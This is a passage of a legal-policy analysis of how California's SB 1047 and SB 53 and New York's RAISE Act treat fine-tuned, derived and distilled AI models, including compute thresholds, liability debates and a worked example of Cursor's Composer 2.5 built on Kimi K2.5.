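The firm had a stronger point about shutdown. It pointed out that the bill then exempted derivatives outside the developer's control from the shutdown duty, but not covered models outside its control. This mattered less in practice than the firm suggested, because a downloaded copy was itself a derivative. The drafters still added the same exemption for covered models before the final vote.

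In a joint letter, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which build or host open models, asked for each party's responsibility to be proportionate to what it could technically do. They singled out the requirement to identify tests that would give "reasonable assurance" about derivatives. They compared a model's developer to the maker of a word processor, who cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

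The comparison to a word processor used to write a ransom note works as an argument against a duty to guarantee good behaviour. It works less well against the final bill, which covered harms that a model materially enabled. A word processor does not materially enable a kidnapping, because the kidnapper could write the note with a pen, but an open-weight model that teaches an unskilled person to attack a power grid does materially enable the attack.

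Wiener replied that existing law was broader than his bill. In his May letter he pointed out that California's Civil Code requires everyone, including AI developers, to take reasonable care not to injure others, and that anyone harmed by a model of any size can sue. Under SB 1047, only the attorney general could sue, and the bill would spell out what reasonable care involved. In July he called the new liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow than existing law".

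SB 1047 would have added to existing law without replacing any of it, so a developer would have faced the attorney general's penalties as well as victims' lawsuits. Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, conceded in May 2024 that the law on AI developers' liability was new and unsettled. The bill would have given developers an explicit duty to consider other people's fine-tunes, even if they were unsure whether they already owed damages for them.

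Andreessen Horowitz answered that ordinary liability for software is limited, because contracts between developers and users often bar negligence claims for purely financial losses. This would not help much in the power-grid case, because the people whose property was damaged had never agreed to the model's licence.

Supporters also corrected claims about the bill's shutdown requirement. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, the AI researcher and author Gary Marcus told Li that, as he understood the latest text, the requirement did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control. He also wrote that developers had to provide only "reasonable safeguards", not remove the risk entirely. He was right on both points, but neither addresses the worry about being sued over a derivative.

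The drafters made several changes that bore on these objections:

| Objection | Change | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| A developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers | In June, shutdown was limited to derivatives the developer controlled; in August, to covered models it controlled | No shutdown duty for downloaded copies |
| A developer cannot guarantee that derivatives are safe | In August, "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" | A duty to test for modifications and guard against them |
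| A developer would answer for criminals who did not need its model | In August, "materially enabled" replaced "enabled", with an exclusion for harms the developer did not cause or materially enable | Liability where the model made a real difference |
| A developer would answer for models that others had retrained extensively | In June, fine-tunes above a fixed amount of compute became new covered models | Responsibility for cheap fine-tunes |
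| Courts could order a model shut down or deleted | In August, the bill stopped listing these remedies | Court orders in general, and any other relief a court thought appropriate |

Wiener sometimes overstated how much the change on retrained models protected developers. Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* reported him saying that a developer would not be liable if someone else had "significantly fine tuned" its model. MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) reported that in September he said the same about cases where someone "tweaks" an open model into what is effectively a different one.

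The original developer would have remained responsible for a model if someone spent $2,000 removing its safeguards, even though that changes what matters most about the model's safety. But a company that spent $50 million training the same model to write better legal briefs could have become responsible for it.

By the time the bill reached the governor, critics were objecting more that compliance would be burdensome than that it would be impossible. The law professor Mark Lemley said in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* that the bill's authors had reduced the harm to open source but that compliance would remain "a significant burden". He also thought it essentially impossible for companies to track changes to their code and make sure an off switch works, though the final bill did not require an off switch for downloaded copies.

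### If the fine-tuner alone had answered

The California Chamber of Commerce argued instead, in a passage quoted by the Assembly committee, that liability "should rest with the user who intended to do harm". This has an obvious moral appeal, since the stranger in the example, not the company, chose to attack the grid.

Making the fine-tuner liable would have done very little to prevent the attack. Someone willing to cause mass harm already faces a long prison sentence, and a further civil penalty is unlikely to change their mind. Only the company releasing the model can prevent the harm before the weights are public. If the bill had made only the fine-tuner responsible, the company would have had no duty under it when deciding whether to publish a model whose safeguards anyone could remove in an afternoon.

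It would also have given companies a reason to publish their model weights. A company that kept its model on its own servers would have had to maintain safeguards for as long as people used it. If it posted the weights, it could have ended its responsibility for every copy others downloaded, including those most likely to be misused.

Making the original developer answer for derivatives also has a drawback. A company that gives its weights away earns little or nothing from most users, but it would bear part of the risk from every one. If it decided not to publish, start-ups and researchers who depend on free models would lose out. In July 2024, Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* predicted a split market, with powerful proprietary models and much weaker open ones. It argued that cautious corporate lawyers would tell Meta not to publish any model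 above the threshold.

The same article compared large models to trucks, which nobody would ban just because a few people turn them into bombs. It raised the question of whether a company sued over a cyberattack could point out that its model had also helped many others defend their systems. The final bill left this unclear. Courts in negligence cases often weigh the usefulness of an activity against its danger, and the phrase "unreasonable risk" comes from that tradition. But the four factors the bill listed for reasonable care all concerned the developer's protocol and handling of risk, not the benefits of open release.

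How much the final wording would have deterred publication depends on what careful testing would have found. If a model with its safeguards stripped gave an attacker little real help, its developer could have published it and kept the test results as a defence. The August change to reasonable care made publishing in that case considerably safer for the developer than it had been under the July wording. If the stripped model was dangerous, better documentation would not have helped, and the developer would have had to keep the weights private or make the underlying model less capable of harm, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of its training data.

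Supporters accepted that outcome. "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped," Mowshowitz told Understanding AI. The article treats this argument as persuasive for truly existential risks but doubtful for ordinary ones. The bill's $500 million damage threshold was far below an existential risk, so a developer might have had to withhold a model over a danger that many critics would have accepted in exchange for open release.

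## Whose computing counts when one company fine-tunes another's model under SB 53 and the RAISE Act?

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act do not make clear whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must count the original developer's computing as well as its own. Both companies' computing probably counts toward whether the result is a frontier model. But only frontier developers have duties under these laws, and the definition of a frontier developer seems to depend on how much computing the company itself used. If so, two companies could together produce a frontier model without either having duties for it.

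### The wording both states share

SB 53, as enacted, has a single threshold of 10^26 operations, whereas SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. The SB 53 count must include "computing for the original training run" as well as later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold requires. The New York State Senate gives the same two definitions for the amended RAISE Act, with only the cross-references changed.

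A fine-tuned model can therefore be a frontier model even if the company that fine-tuned it is not a frontier developer.

There are two competing readings of how to count a fine-tuner's compute. The fine-tuner adds its own operations to the original developer's total under the inherited-compute reading, but counts only its own under the own-compute reading.

### The case for inherited compute

The sentence on which computing counts refers to "a preceding foundation model" and "the original training run" without specifying whose model it must be or who must have carried out the run. When a company fine-tunes a model it has downloaded, the obvious candidate for the original run is the one that produced that model. This reading also makes technical sense, because a fine-tuned model keeps most of what it learned in that run.

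This is a strong argument about the model. Whether it extends to the developer depends on the end of the developer definition, which requires the person to have used enough computing to meet the "technical specifications found in subdivision (i)". Subdivision (i) contains both the 10^26 threshold and the sentence defining what computing counts toward it. If that sentence is one of the specifications, a fine-tuner has used enough computing once the combined total passes 10^26.

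Another clue is the definition of catastrophic risk, which in both states includes a frontier model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The word "its" suggests that the drafters expected every frontier model to have a frontier developer, whereas under the own-compute reading a frontier model could have none.

SB 53 also directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, one of which is to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced AI systems. Splitting the work between two companies does not make a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations any safer.

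### The case for own compute

The simplest argument against counting the original developer's computing toward the fine-tuning company is based on the definition's wording. It refers to computing that "the person has used, or intends to use", and a company that downloads a set of weights did not use the computing that produced them.

Part of the definition would also seem redundant if inherited computing counted. Every finished frontier model has used more than 10^26 operations in total, including any inherited computing, so the drafters could have stopped at "a person who has trained a frontier model". Courts generally try to give each phrase of a statute some effect. The extra words could be meant to cover unfinished training runs, since a model halfway through training may not have reached 10^26 operations, but "intends to use" still brings its developer under the law. That explains "intends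 to use" well, but "has used" less well.

Counting inherited compute would also make some hobbyists frontier developers. Suppose a hobbyist downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^20 more, which costs $100 at the earlier price of $1 per 10^18 operations. The hobbyist would inherit all the compute from the original run and become a frontier developer, who must publish a report before releasing the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. SB 53 has no minimum spending threshold for fine-tuners, unlike SB 1047, which treated a fine-tuner as a developer only if it spent more than $10 million.

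The phrase "other material modifications" might slightly limit which fine-tuning counts, since it implies that fine-tuning must be material too. But removing a model's safeguards can take little computing and still be material. The problem would also grow as more open-weight models passed the threshold. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) says that rising investment and better computing could bring more models, and so more developers, within the law.

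California's legislature said in its findings that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It added that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Legislators apparently accepted that SB 53 would leave out some dangerous models, which weakens any argument that courts must interpret it to close every gap.

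There is also a practical objection. A company knows how much computing it has used, but it may not know how much went into a model it downloaded. It is hard to see how a company can "intend" to exceed a threshold when it does not know most of the total that counts toward it.

A more radical version of the own-compute reading would apply to the model too. The counting sentence mentions only one developer, so the drafters may have been thinking of a company that keeps updating its own model. On that view, nobody adds together the computing of two unrelated companies. This version is harder to reconcile with the phrase "a preceding foundation model", because the drafters could easily have written "its preceding foundation model".

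On balance, the text supports counting everyone's computing when deciding whether the model is covered, but only the company's own when deciding whether the company is a covered developer. The second question is much closer, and a court worried about evasion could reasonably decide it the other way.

### A frontier model with no frontier developer

Suppose company A trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights. That is a fifth below the threshold of 10^26, so A has no duties under either law. Company B downloads the model and trains it further with 3 × 10^25 operations. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold, though neither company reached it alone.

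B is a frontier developer if the compute it inherited from A counts, but not if only its own compute counts, because B itself used less than a third of the required amount. A is not a frontier developer on either reading. It arguably "initiated the training" of what later became a frontier model, but it never used or intended to use more than 8 × 10^25 operations.

| Original run | Fine-tuning | Total | Frontier developer, inherited compute | Frontier developer, own compute |
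|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^25 by A | 3 × 10^25 by B | 9 × 10^25 | Nobody | Nobody |
| 8 × 10^25 by A | 3 × 10^25 by B | 1.1 × 10^26 | B | Nobody |
| 8 × 10^25 by A | 1.2 × 10^26 by B | 2 × 10^26 | B | B |
| 2 × 10^26 by A | 10^20 by a hobbyist | Just over 2 × 10^26 | A and the hobbyist | A |

Under the own-compute reading, the model in the second row is a frontier model, but no frontier developer trained it. Nobody has to publish a report when B releases it, and nobody has to report a critical safety incident. It might therefore seem not to matter whether the law calls it a frontier model.

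B's duties change if it is already a frontier developer because of another model. A frontier developer must publish a report whenever it releases a new frontier model, and a large developer's risk framework must cover all its frontier models. A large laboratory that retrained A's model past the threshold would therefore have to treat the result like its own frontier models, while a company with no frontier model of its own could release the same weights without having these duties.

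The result is stranger when a third company modifies the model. Suppose company C takes B's model and adds 10^24 operations. For C's model, "the developer" is presumably C. On a strict reading, the count then includes A's original run and C's own changes but leaves out B's 3 × 10^25 operations, because C did not apply them. C's model would count as 8.1 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold, although it contains all the training that put B's model above it. A court could avoid this result by reading "shall include" as not limiting the count to the listed items, or by treating everything up to B's release as the original training run.

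### The Lawfare analysis

The fullest published discussion of the problem is Justin Curl's *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (2025), an article for the legal site Lawfare. Curl, then a Harvard law student advising New Mexico's attorney general on technology, asks whether developers who fine-tune an open-weight model should count the base model's training compute. He answers that SB 53 "seems to say yes", because its compute threshold covers several stages of training.

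He sees two difficulties with that answer. The first is that the computing used to train the original model can be hard to trace. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen family of open-weight models, did not disclose how much computing it used to train Qwen. A company that builds on Qwen may not know whether it has crossed the computing threshold, and neither would a regulator.

SB 53 does little to help a fine-tuner learn how much computing went into the original model. The report that a frontier developer publishes at release must cover the model's languages and intended uses, among other things, but not its training compute. A fine-tuner can at least infer from such a report that the original model was over the threshold. If the original was just under it, like A's, the developer doesn't have to publish anything, and this is when the fine-tuner most needs the figure. B, for example,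 has to know whether A used more or less than 7 × 10^25 operations.

Curl also argues that cumulative counting could cover companies the legislature did not mean to regulate. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen extensively. If it fine-tuned Qwen for customer service, he argues, it might technically be a frontier developer, although its business has nothing to do with advancing AI.

In the Airbnb example, fine-tuning Qwen for customer service takes very little computing, so Airbnb could cross the threshold only if the Qwen model it started from was already over it or extremely close. Airbnb could also argue that its model is not a frontier model, a point Curl does not discuss. A frontier model must be a foundation model, "designed for generality of output", and a model retrained to handle bookings and refunds may no longer be one.

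Curl also sees a danger if fine-tuners do not inherit the original model's compute. Companies such as Cursor (code editing), Harvey (AI tools for lawyers) and Character.AI (companion chatbots) could then avoid the law by fine-tuning open-weight models, and offer capabilities at or near the frontier with little oversight.

He suggests a compromise that would count all the computing behind a model but limit the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. He admits that the compromise has its own ambiguities. It also wouldn't solve the tracing problem, because a company with a substantial AI business would still need to know how much computing went into the models it downloaded.

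Curl wants California's Department of Technology to make this change, but the department can only recommend new definitions, which the legislature would have to adopt. He bases his case for counting inherited compute on the stages of training that the threshold includes, which bear on whether the model is a frontier model. He does not address the words "the person has used", which are the best evidence that a fine-tuner need not be a frontier developer even when its model exceeds the threshold.

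### What lawyers and officials have said

Other commentators mostly describe the threshold as cumulative. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* refers to "cumulative compute" from initial training and later fine-tuning or modifications. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Davis Polk says both states' thresholds include later training or fine-tuning "applied to a preceding foundation model", but omits the statutory words "the developer".

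These descriptions fit the inherited-compute reading but support it only weakly, because they don't address what happens when another company did the original training run. They explain which kinds of training count, and everyone agrees on that when one company does all the training.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* says that companies are not frontier developers if they "only use, deploy, license, host, or build applications on top of" other companies' models. This is clearly right for a company that sends requests to a model over the internet, because it has not trained anything. A company that changes the weights does more than build an application, so the list does not settle whether it is a frontier developer. The firm also advises each organisation to check whether "its current training" exceeds or is intended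 to exceed the threshold. That wording suggests that only the company's own compute counts, although the firm may not have had fine-tuners in mind.

Neither state appears to have issued guidance on whose computing counts. The California Department of Technology's page on its review of the definitions repeats the criteria in the statute. California's register of agency reports has an entry titled *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, which showed no report filed as of August 2026.

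Earlier drafts of SB 53 might have let California's attorney general settle this question by regulation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, they gave the office rulemaking power over the definitions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of that power among the bill's amendments. The attorney general can still publish an opinion or sue a fine-tuner, but a court would then have to decide what the definitions mean.

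New York differs because its Department of Financial Services can adopt rules "as needed" to carry out the amended RAISE Act, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. The department could require fine-tuners to count the original developer's compute along with their own, or state that they need not. Any rule must stay within the statute, but the statute's wording allows either choice. A New York rule would not bind California, so the same statutory sentence could mean different things in the two states.

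Governor Hochul complained that the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act lacked "adequate specificity", and the text that replaced it is still not very specific about fine-tuning.

### Composer 2.5 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor's Composer 2.5 is a real example of how the count works. The company released it in May 2026 and built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to *Introducing Composer 2.5*.

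Cursor had been less open about the previous version. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* recounts that when Cursor released Composer 2 in March, outsiders discovered that it was based on Kimi K2.5. Moonshot then confirmed this in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), calling the arrangement "an authorized commercial partnership". Before that, a regulator would have had trouble discovering that Composer 2 was built on an earlier foundation model, let alone how much computing that model had taken.

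The training was far more extensive than ordinary fine-tuning. For Composer 2, Cursor first continued the base model's pretraining on a large dataset, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions, updating all the weights, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor trained Composer 2.5 in much the same way. The continued pretraining and the reinforcement learning both clearly count as modifications of a preceding foundation model.

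Cursor has not published a total in operations, but a rough estimate is possible. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Digital Applied (2026) puts the training data for Kimi K2, the model from which Moonshot developed K2.5, at 15.5 trillion tokens. Assuming that K2 had the same number of active parameters, the usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

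Cursor's *Composer* says 85 percent of Composer 2.5's compute went into the company's additional training and reinforcement learning. BestHub, citing Cursor's chart, reports that Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 account for 7.5 percent each. If 3 × 10^24 operations are 7.5 percent of the total, the total is about 4 × 10^25.

| Stage | Company | Share of compute | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 7.5% | 3 × 10^24 |
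| Further training for Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 7.5% | 3 × 10^24 |
| Composer training | Cursor | 85% | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Total | | 100% | 4 × 10^25 |

On these figures, Composer 2.5 is not a frontier model on either reading, because the combined total is 40 percent of the threshold and Cursor's own share is 34 percent. SB 1047 would not have covered it either. Cursor's share exceeds that bill's fine-tuning threshold, but that threshold applied only to fine-tunes of covered models, and Kimi K2.5 was far too small to be a covered model.

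Lee Robinson, who leads product work at Cursor, wrote earlier, in a March post quoted by Digital Applied, that about a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from the base model. The same estimate of 6 × 10^24 operations for Moonshot's two stages then implies a total of about 2.4 × 10^25 for Composer 2, so a rise to 4 × 10^25 for its successor is plausible.

The largest uncertainty is what Cursor's percentages measure. "Compute" usually means operations, but the chart might show time on chips. Cursor trained Composer 2 on Nvidia's B300 chips with 8-bit numbers, which allow more operations per hour than the more precise formats developers have long used. The statutes count every operation equally, whatever its precision. If the percentages measure chip time, and Cursor's chips performed about three times as many operations per hour as Moonshot's, Composer 2.5 would be close to or over the threshold.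 A difference that large is possible if Moonshot used an older generation of chips.

Even then, if Cursor did 85 percent of the computing, the two readings would give different results only for totals between 10^26 and about 1.18 × 10^26, where Cursor's own share reaches 10^26. The choice of reading matters much more for a light fine-tune of a very large model, where someone else did nearly all the computing.

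Composer 2.5 also shows the limits of Curl's worry about companies using open-weight models to avoid the law. On Cursor's figures, it scored 79.8 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing software in several programming languages, compared with 80.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 77.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It was well behind GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench, another coding test, but close to the leading models of the time at much of what it was built to do. If the estimate is right, counting inherited compute would not have brought Composer 2.5 under the law, because near-frontier coding ability had become possible with well under 10^26 operations.

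### The larger model trained with SpaceXAI

When Cursor launched Composer 2.5, it also said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much total compute. Ten times the estimate above is 4 × 10^26 operations, four times the threshold.

A model trained from scratch has no preceding foundation model, so there is no earlier computing to count, and it would be a frontier model on either reading. The definition of a frontier developer also covers someone who has started a training run and intends to use enough computing to qualify. If the estimate is right, at least one of the two companies was probably a frontier developer under SB 53 by May 2026, before the model was finished.

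It is less clear whether both were. Each would qualify if it supplied more than a quarter of the 4 × 10^26 operations. But SB 53 does not explain how to divide the computing in a joint run when one partner owns the chips and the other contributes data and training methods. Cursor attributed the expected improvement to SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 cluster and to the two companies' "combined data and training techniques". SpaceXAI could argue that it alone used the computing, or that both companies used all of it together.

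In July, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) described it as the first model the company had trained with Cursor. It was probably the model announced in May, although the tenfold figure was a plan and the final run may have been larger or smaller.

### Is a coding model a foundation model?

Training compute matters only if the model is a foundation model, meaning one that is broadly trained, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks. A company that fine-tunes a general model for a single purpose could argue that the result is not designed for generality, however much computing went into it.

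Cursor has published some evidence for that argument. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* calls the model "a specialized model designed for agentic software engineering" and attributes its performance partly to "specializing entirely on coding ability". If "designed" refers to what the latest developer intended, Cursor intended to build a model specialized for software engineering.

The same report describes a model with quite general abilities. Composer 2 can search the web, read and edit files and run commands. Users commonly ask it to change code, but also to answer questions, write plans and monitor long-running jobs. Code is also an unusually broad kind of output, since a program can analyse medical records, control a machine or attack a network.

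The other two conditions are easier for Composer to meet. Kimi K2.5 was a general model before Cursor modified it. If a court counts the original training run towards compute, it would have little reason to ignore the data used in that run. Fine-tuning on code does not erase the earlier training, so the model remains adaptable to other tasks.

The purpose of the laws supports covering coding models. Both laws name cyberattacks carried out without human supervision as a catastrophic risk, and a model that excels at programming is more likely to be capable of one than a general chatbot of the same size. It would be strange if a developer could escape the laws by making its model better at code. Cursor's description still gives it a reasonable defence, because the drafters wrote "designed for" rather than "capable of". Airbnb would have a stronger defence if it trained a customer-service model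 to refuse every other kind of request.

SpaceXAI could hardly argue that the larger model, Grok 4.5, was also only for programming, because it released the model as part of its Grok family, which it offers as general assistants.

### Revenue and ownership

The consequences of being a frontier developer depend on revenue. Under SB 53, only large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million, can incur civil penalties. Davis Polk says New York likewise reserves its heaviest requirements and the related civil enforcement for large frontier developers. So even if the original model's compute counted toward the hobbyist's total in the earlier example and made the hobbyist a frontier developer, they would face little risk of penalties in either state.

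Because the revenue does not have to come from AI, inherited compute would affect fine-tuners very unevenly. A travel company with billions in bookings would need a full risk framework for a lightly modified frontier model, while a start-up that made a more dangerous model from the same weights would have to file only the basic report and incident notices.

A fine-tuner can also become a large developer by being bought. The test combines a developer's revenue with that of its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, on 14 August 2026 (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*), and Anysphere became a wholly owned subsidiary. Cursor was renamed Grok Build on 30 November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially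 Grok-ified*).

Before the sale, it was uncertain whether Cursor would have passed the revenue test. Its annualised revenue had reached $1 billion in November 2025, according to Digital Applied, but that figure is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. The legal test is based on what a company actually received over the calendar year, which can be much less than the annualised figure if the company is growing fast.

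Now SpaceX's revenue from rockets and satellites counts too, and it is far above $500 million. The definition does not specify whether a company must have been an affiliate during the year the revenue was earned, so until the end of 2026 Cursor could argue that SpaceX's 2025 revenue should not count because SpaceX did not own Cursor then. From 1 January 2027, the relevant revenue in both states will be from 2026, when SpaceX owned Cursor for more than four months. The RAISE Act also takes effect that day, so the argument will probably never matter in New York.

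SpaceX's revenue cannot by itself make Cursor a frontier developer. The affiliate rule appears only in the definition of a *large* frontier developer, and it counts affiliates' revenue but not their computing. If the estimate is right, Composer 2.5 remains below the threshold regardless of who owns Cursor.

If only a company's own computing counts, a corporate group could stay under the threshold by splitting training between its companies. A parent company could train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and have a subsidiary add another 3 × 10^25. Neither would reach the threshold on its own, although the same shareholders own both.

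New York's law defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so the parent and the subsidiary could count as one person that used 1.1 × 10^26 operations. That definition might also cover two unrelated companies that planned their training together, but probably not a company that only downloaded another's weights. SB 1047 had similar wording, but SB 53 doesn't define a person. California's attorney general would have to persuade a court that the instruction to interpret SB 53 liberally leads to the same result.

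## Why did New York cover distilled models in 2025 and drop them in 2026?

The RAISE Act as passed covered some distilled models because Alex Bores, the Assembly member who introduced it, wanted to reach companies like DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that American rivals accuse of training on their models' answers. As drafted, the distillation clause would mostly have applied to the cheaper models of large American laboratories, and probably not to DeepSeek. The 2026 amendment dropped the clause along with most of the original text, and neither the governor nor the legislature appears to have said why it dropped that clause in particular.

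### The 2025 definitions

Distillation avoids a compute threshold more completely than fine-tuning does. A distilled model, or student, usually has its own weights, so it is harder to argue that the compute used to train the larger model, its teacher, should count toward the threshold.

SB 1047's final text had no rule for distilled models, because it counted only copies of a covered model as derivatives and a distilled model is not a copy. When Bores introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, a supporter's post, *NY State Has a New Frontier Model Bill*, called the bill's treatment of distillation the biggest difference from earlier SB 1047-style bills.

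In the New York State Senate's text of the bill as passed, a model counted as a frontier model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or if it was made by applying "knowledge distillation" to such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. The bill defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Because using the output was enough, the definition applied even if a company had no access to the larger model's weights and collected answers through a rival's public service, with or without permission.

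The definition was limited to supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples that include the answer to imitate. That covers a student model copying its teacher's text, but probably not one that learns by reinforcement while the teacher only grades its attempts. The definition also excluded a student as large as its teacher and, arguably, one that matched its teacher only at programming. In *The RAISE Act*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Bores described students whose performance was as broad as the original's.

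The $5 million floor was also open to dispute. The act defined compute cost as the market price of the computing in a model's "final training run". A teacher normally generates its examples before that run, so a distiller could probably have left out what it paid for them. A company that spent $20 million training a student on ordinary text, then $1 million training it on a teacher's answers, might have argued that only the $1 million run was final. The clause referred to the compute cost "for such model", which suggests that the whole $21 million counted, but the word "final" would have given the company's argument some support.

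An earlier version of the bill set no minimum cost in this definition, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB The RAISE Act*. This would have mattered more to the big laboratories, which would have needed safety documents for every cheap distilled model they released, than to the company in the reader's example. The reader worried that the act would cover a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on specialized models if an intern then distilled a huge open-weight model for a couple of hundred dollars. That overstates the danger, because only spending on frontier models counted towards the $100 million that triggered the act's duties.

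### Who would have had duties for a distilled model

The act put duties only on a "large developer", meaning a person who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. If a newcomer distilled a rival's model for $6 million, its only spending on such compute, the student would be a frontier model but the newcomer would not be a large developer. It would not have had to write a safety protocol or report incidents. It could also have released a distilled model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the act forbade large developers to do.

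The newcomer would have had to make 17 such models, at a total cost of $102 million, before the act applied to it. By then it might already have released the first 16, and the act required a safety protocol only before release.

A company that trained a frontier model from scratch, by contrast, had spent over $100 million on that model alone, so it was automatically a large developer, and the distillation clause extended its duties to the smaller models it distilled. Laboratories make many such models. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to give customers a fast, cheap option. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) also lists OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as distilled models. Whether any of these would have qualified depends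 on how much the larger model cost to train and how closely the smaller one matched it.

At first the clause might have covered no models. Mowshowitz asked o3-pro, an OpenAI model, how many existing distilled models had cost over $5 million. Its answer was probably none, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku as a possible exception. It predicted that by 2029 about six American companies would be training frontier models and six more would be spending over $5 million on a distillation. A chatbot's guess is weak evidence, and the six distillers would have had no obligations until each had spent $100 million on frontier models.

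The teacher also had to qualify as a frontier model through its own training compute and cost; being distilled from a frontier model was not enough. If a second company distilled the newcomer's $6 million student, the result was not a frontier model, however close its abilities were to the original's. A company could have exploited this by training its product on an intermediate model's answers. The attorney general might have argued that the original's output had still trained the product indirectly, but the definition fits that argument poorly.

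The table assumes a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 operations for $200 million, at the earlier price of $1 per 10^18 operations.

| Distilled model | RAISE Act as passed | Current law in both states |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's developer makes a student for $6 million | Frontier model, with full duties | Not a frontier model |
| A newcomer makes a student for $6 million | Frontier model, with no duties | Not a frontier model |
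| The newcomer makes its seventeenth such student | Frontier model, with full duties | Not a frontier model |
| Another company distils the newcomer's student for $6 million | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model |
| The teacher's developer makes a student for $2 million | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model |
| The teacher's developer trains a student with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $120 million | Frontier model, with full duties | Frontier model, if it is a foundation model |

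### Selling a model outright

The June 2025 text also covered sales. If a developer transferred "full intellectual property rights" in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, the buyer became the large developer and took on the duties from then on, even if it had trained nothing itself. Publishing weights under an ordinary open licence would not have transferred the duties, because the publisher keeps its rights and gives users only permission. A sale in which the seller kept the right to use the model in its own products would not have transferred them either.

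It is less clear whether a buyer could take on duties that the seller never had. Suppose the newcomer sells its $6 million student outright. The clause applied whenever "a person" transferred a model, so read literally, it would make the buyer a large developer even though the newcomer was not one. But it would be odd for a sale to create duties that nobody had before, and the words "the large developer" suggest that the buyer replaces an existing large developer.

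But the clause came directly after an exemption for universities doing academic research. Davis Wright Tremaine took the exemption to cover only research "that is not subsequently assigned to another party". On that view, the clause stopped a company from avoiding the act by having a university train a model and then buying it. The clause could do that only if a buyer could take on duties that the seller did not have.

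### Bores and DeepSeek

Bores told interviewer Nathan Labenz that the distillation clause was "largely in response to DeepSeek". DeepSeek had unsettled markets with a model that competed with leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*.

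Bores wanted the law to cover the first companies to reach a capability and also those, especially overseas, that followed with similar risks. When Labenz asked what would be lost by deleting the clause, Bores answered that the bill would then not cover anything like DeepSeek. Andrew Gounardes, the Senate sponsor, does not appear to have explained the clause separately outside the legislature.

Bores accepted that the provision on distilled models would have missed the DeepSeek model that prompted it. He believed that DeepSeek had trained that model on the output of OpenAI's o1, and that training o1 had taken fewer than 10^26 operations. He said a future DeepSeek model would have "all these requirements" if it was available in New York.

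That would have been true only if DeepSeek had also spent $100 million on frontier models. Labenz recalled that DeepSeek had put the training cost of its V3 model at about $6 million, which would place it in the same position as the newcomer. Bores explained the spending test in the interview, using the example of a company making 20 distilled models at $5 million each, but a spending test is a strange way to reach a company best known for spending very little.

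He chose the $100 million test, and kept it, because people had objected that earlier bills would burden start-ups. If the legislature had removed the test for distillers, the act would have covered the newcomer, but also every start-up that spent $6 million on a good distilled model. No single spending threshold could cover low-cost distillers and still exempt small companies.

Coverage would also have been hard to prove. If a distiller denied everything, the attorney general would have had to show whose output it had used, that the teacher model was larger than the student, and that the teacher met both the compute and cost tests. The distiller's competitors would have held much of that evidence.

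### The objections

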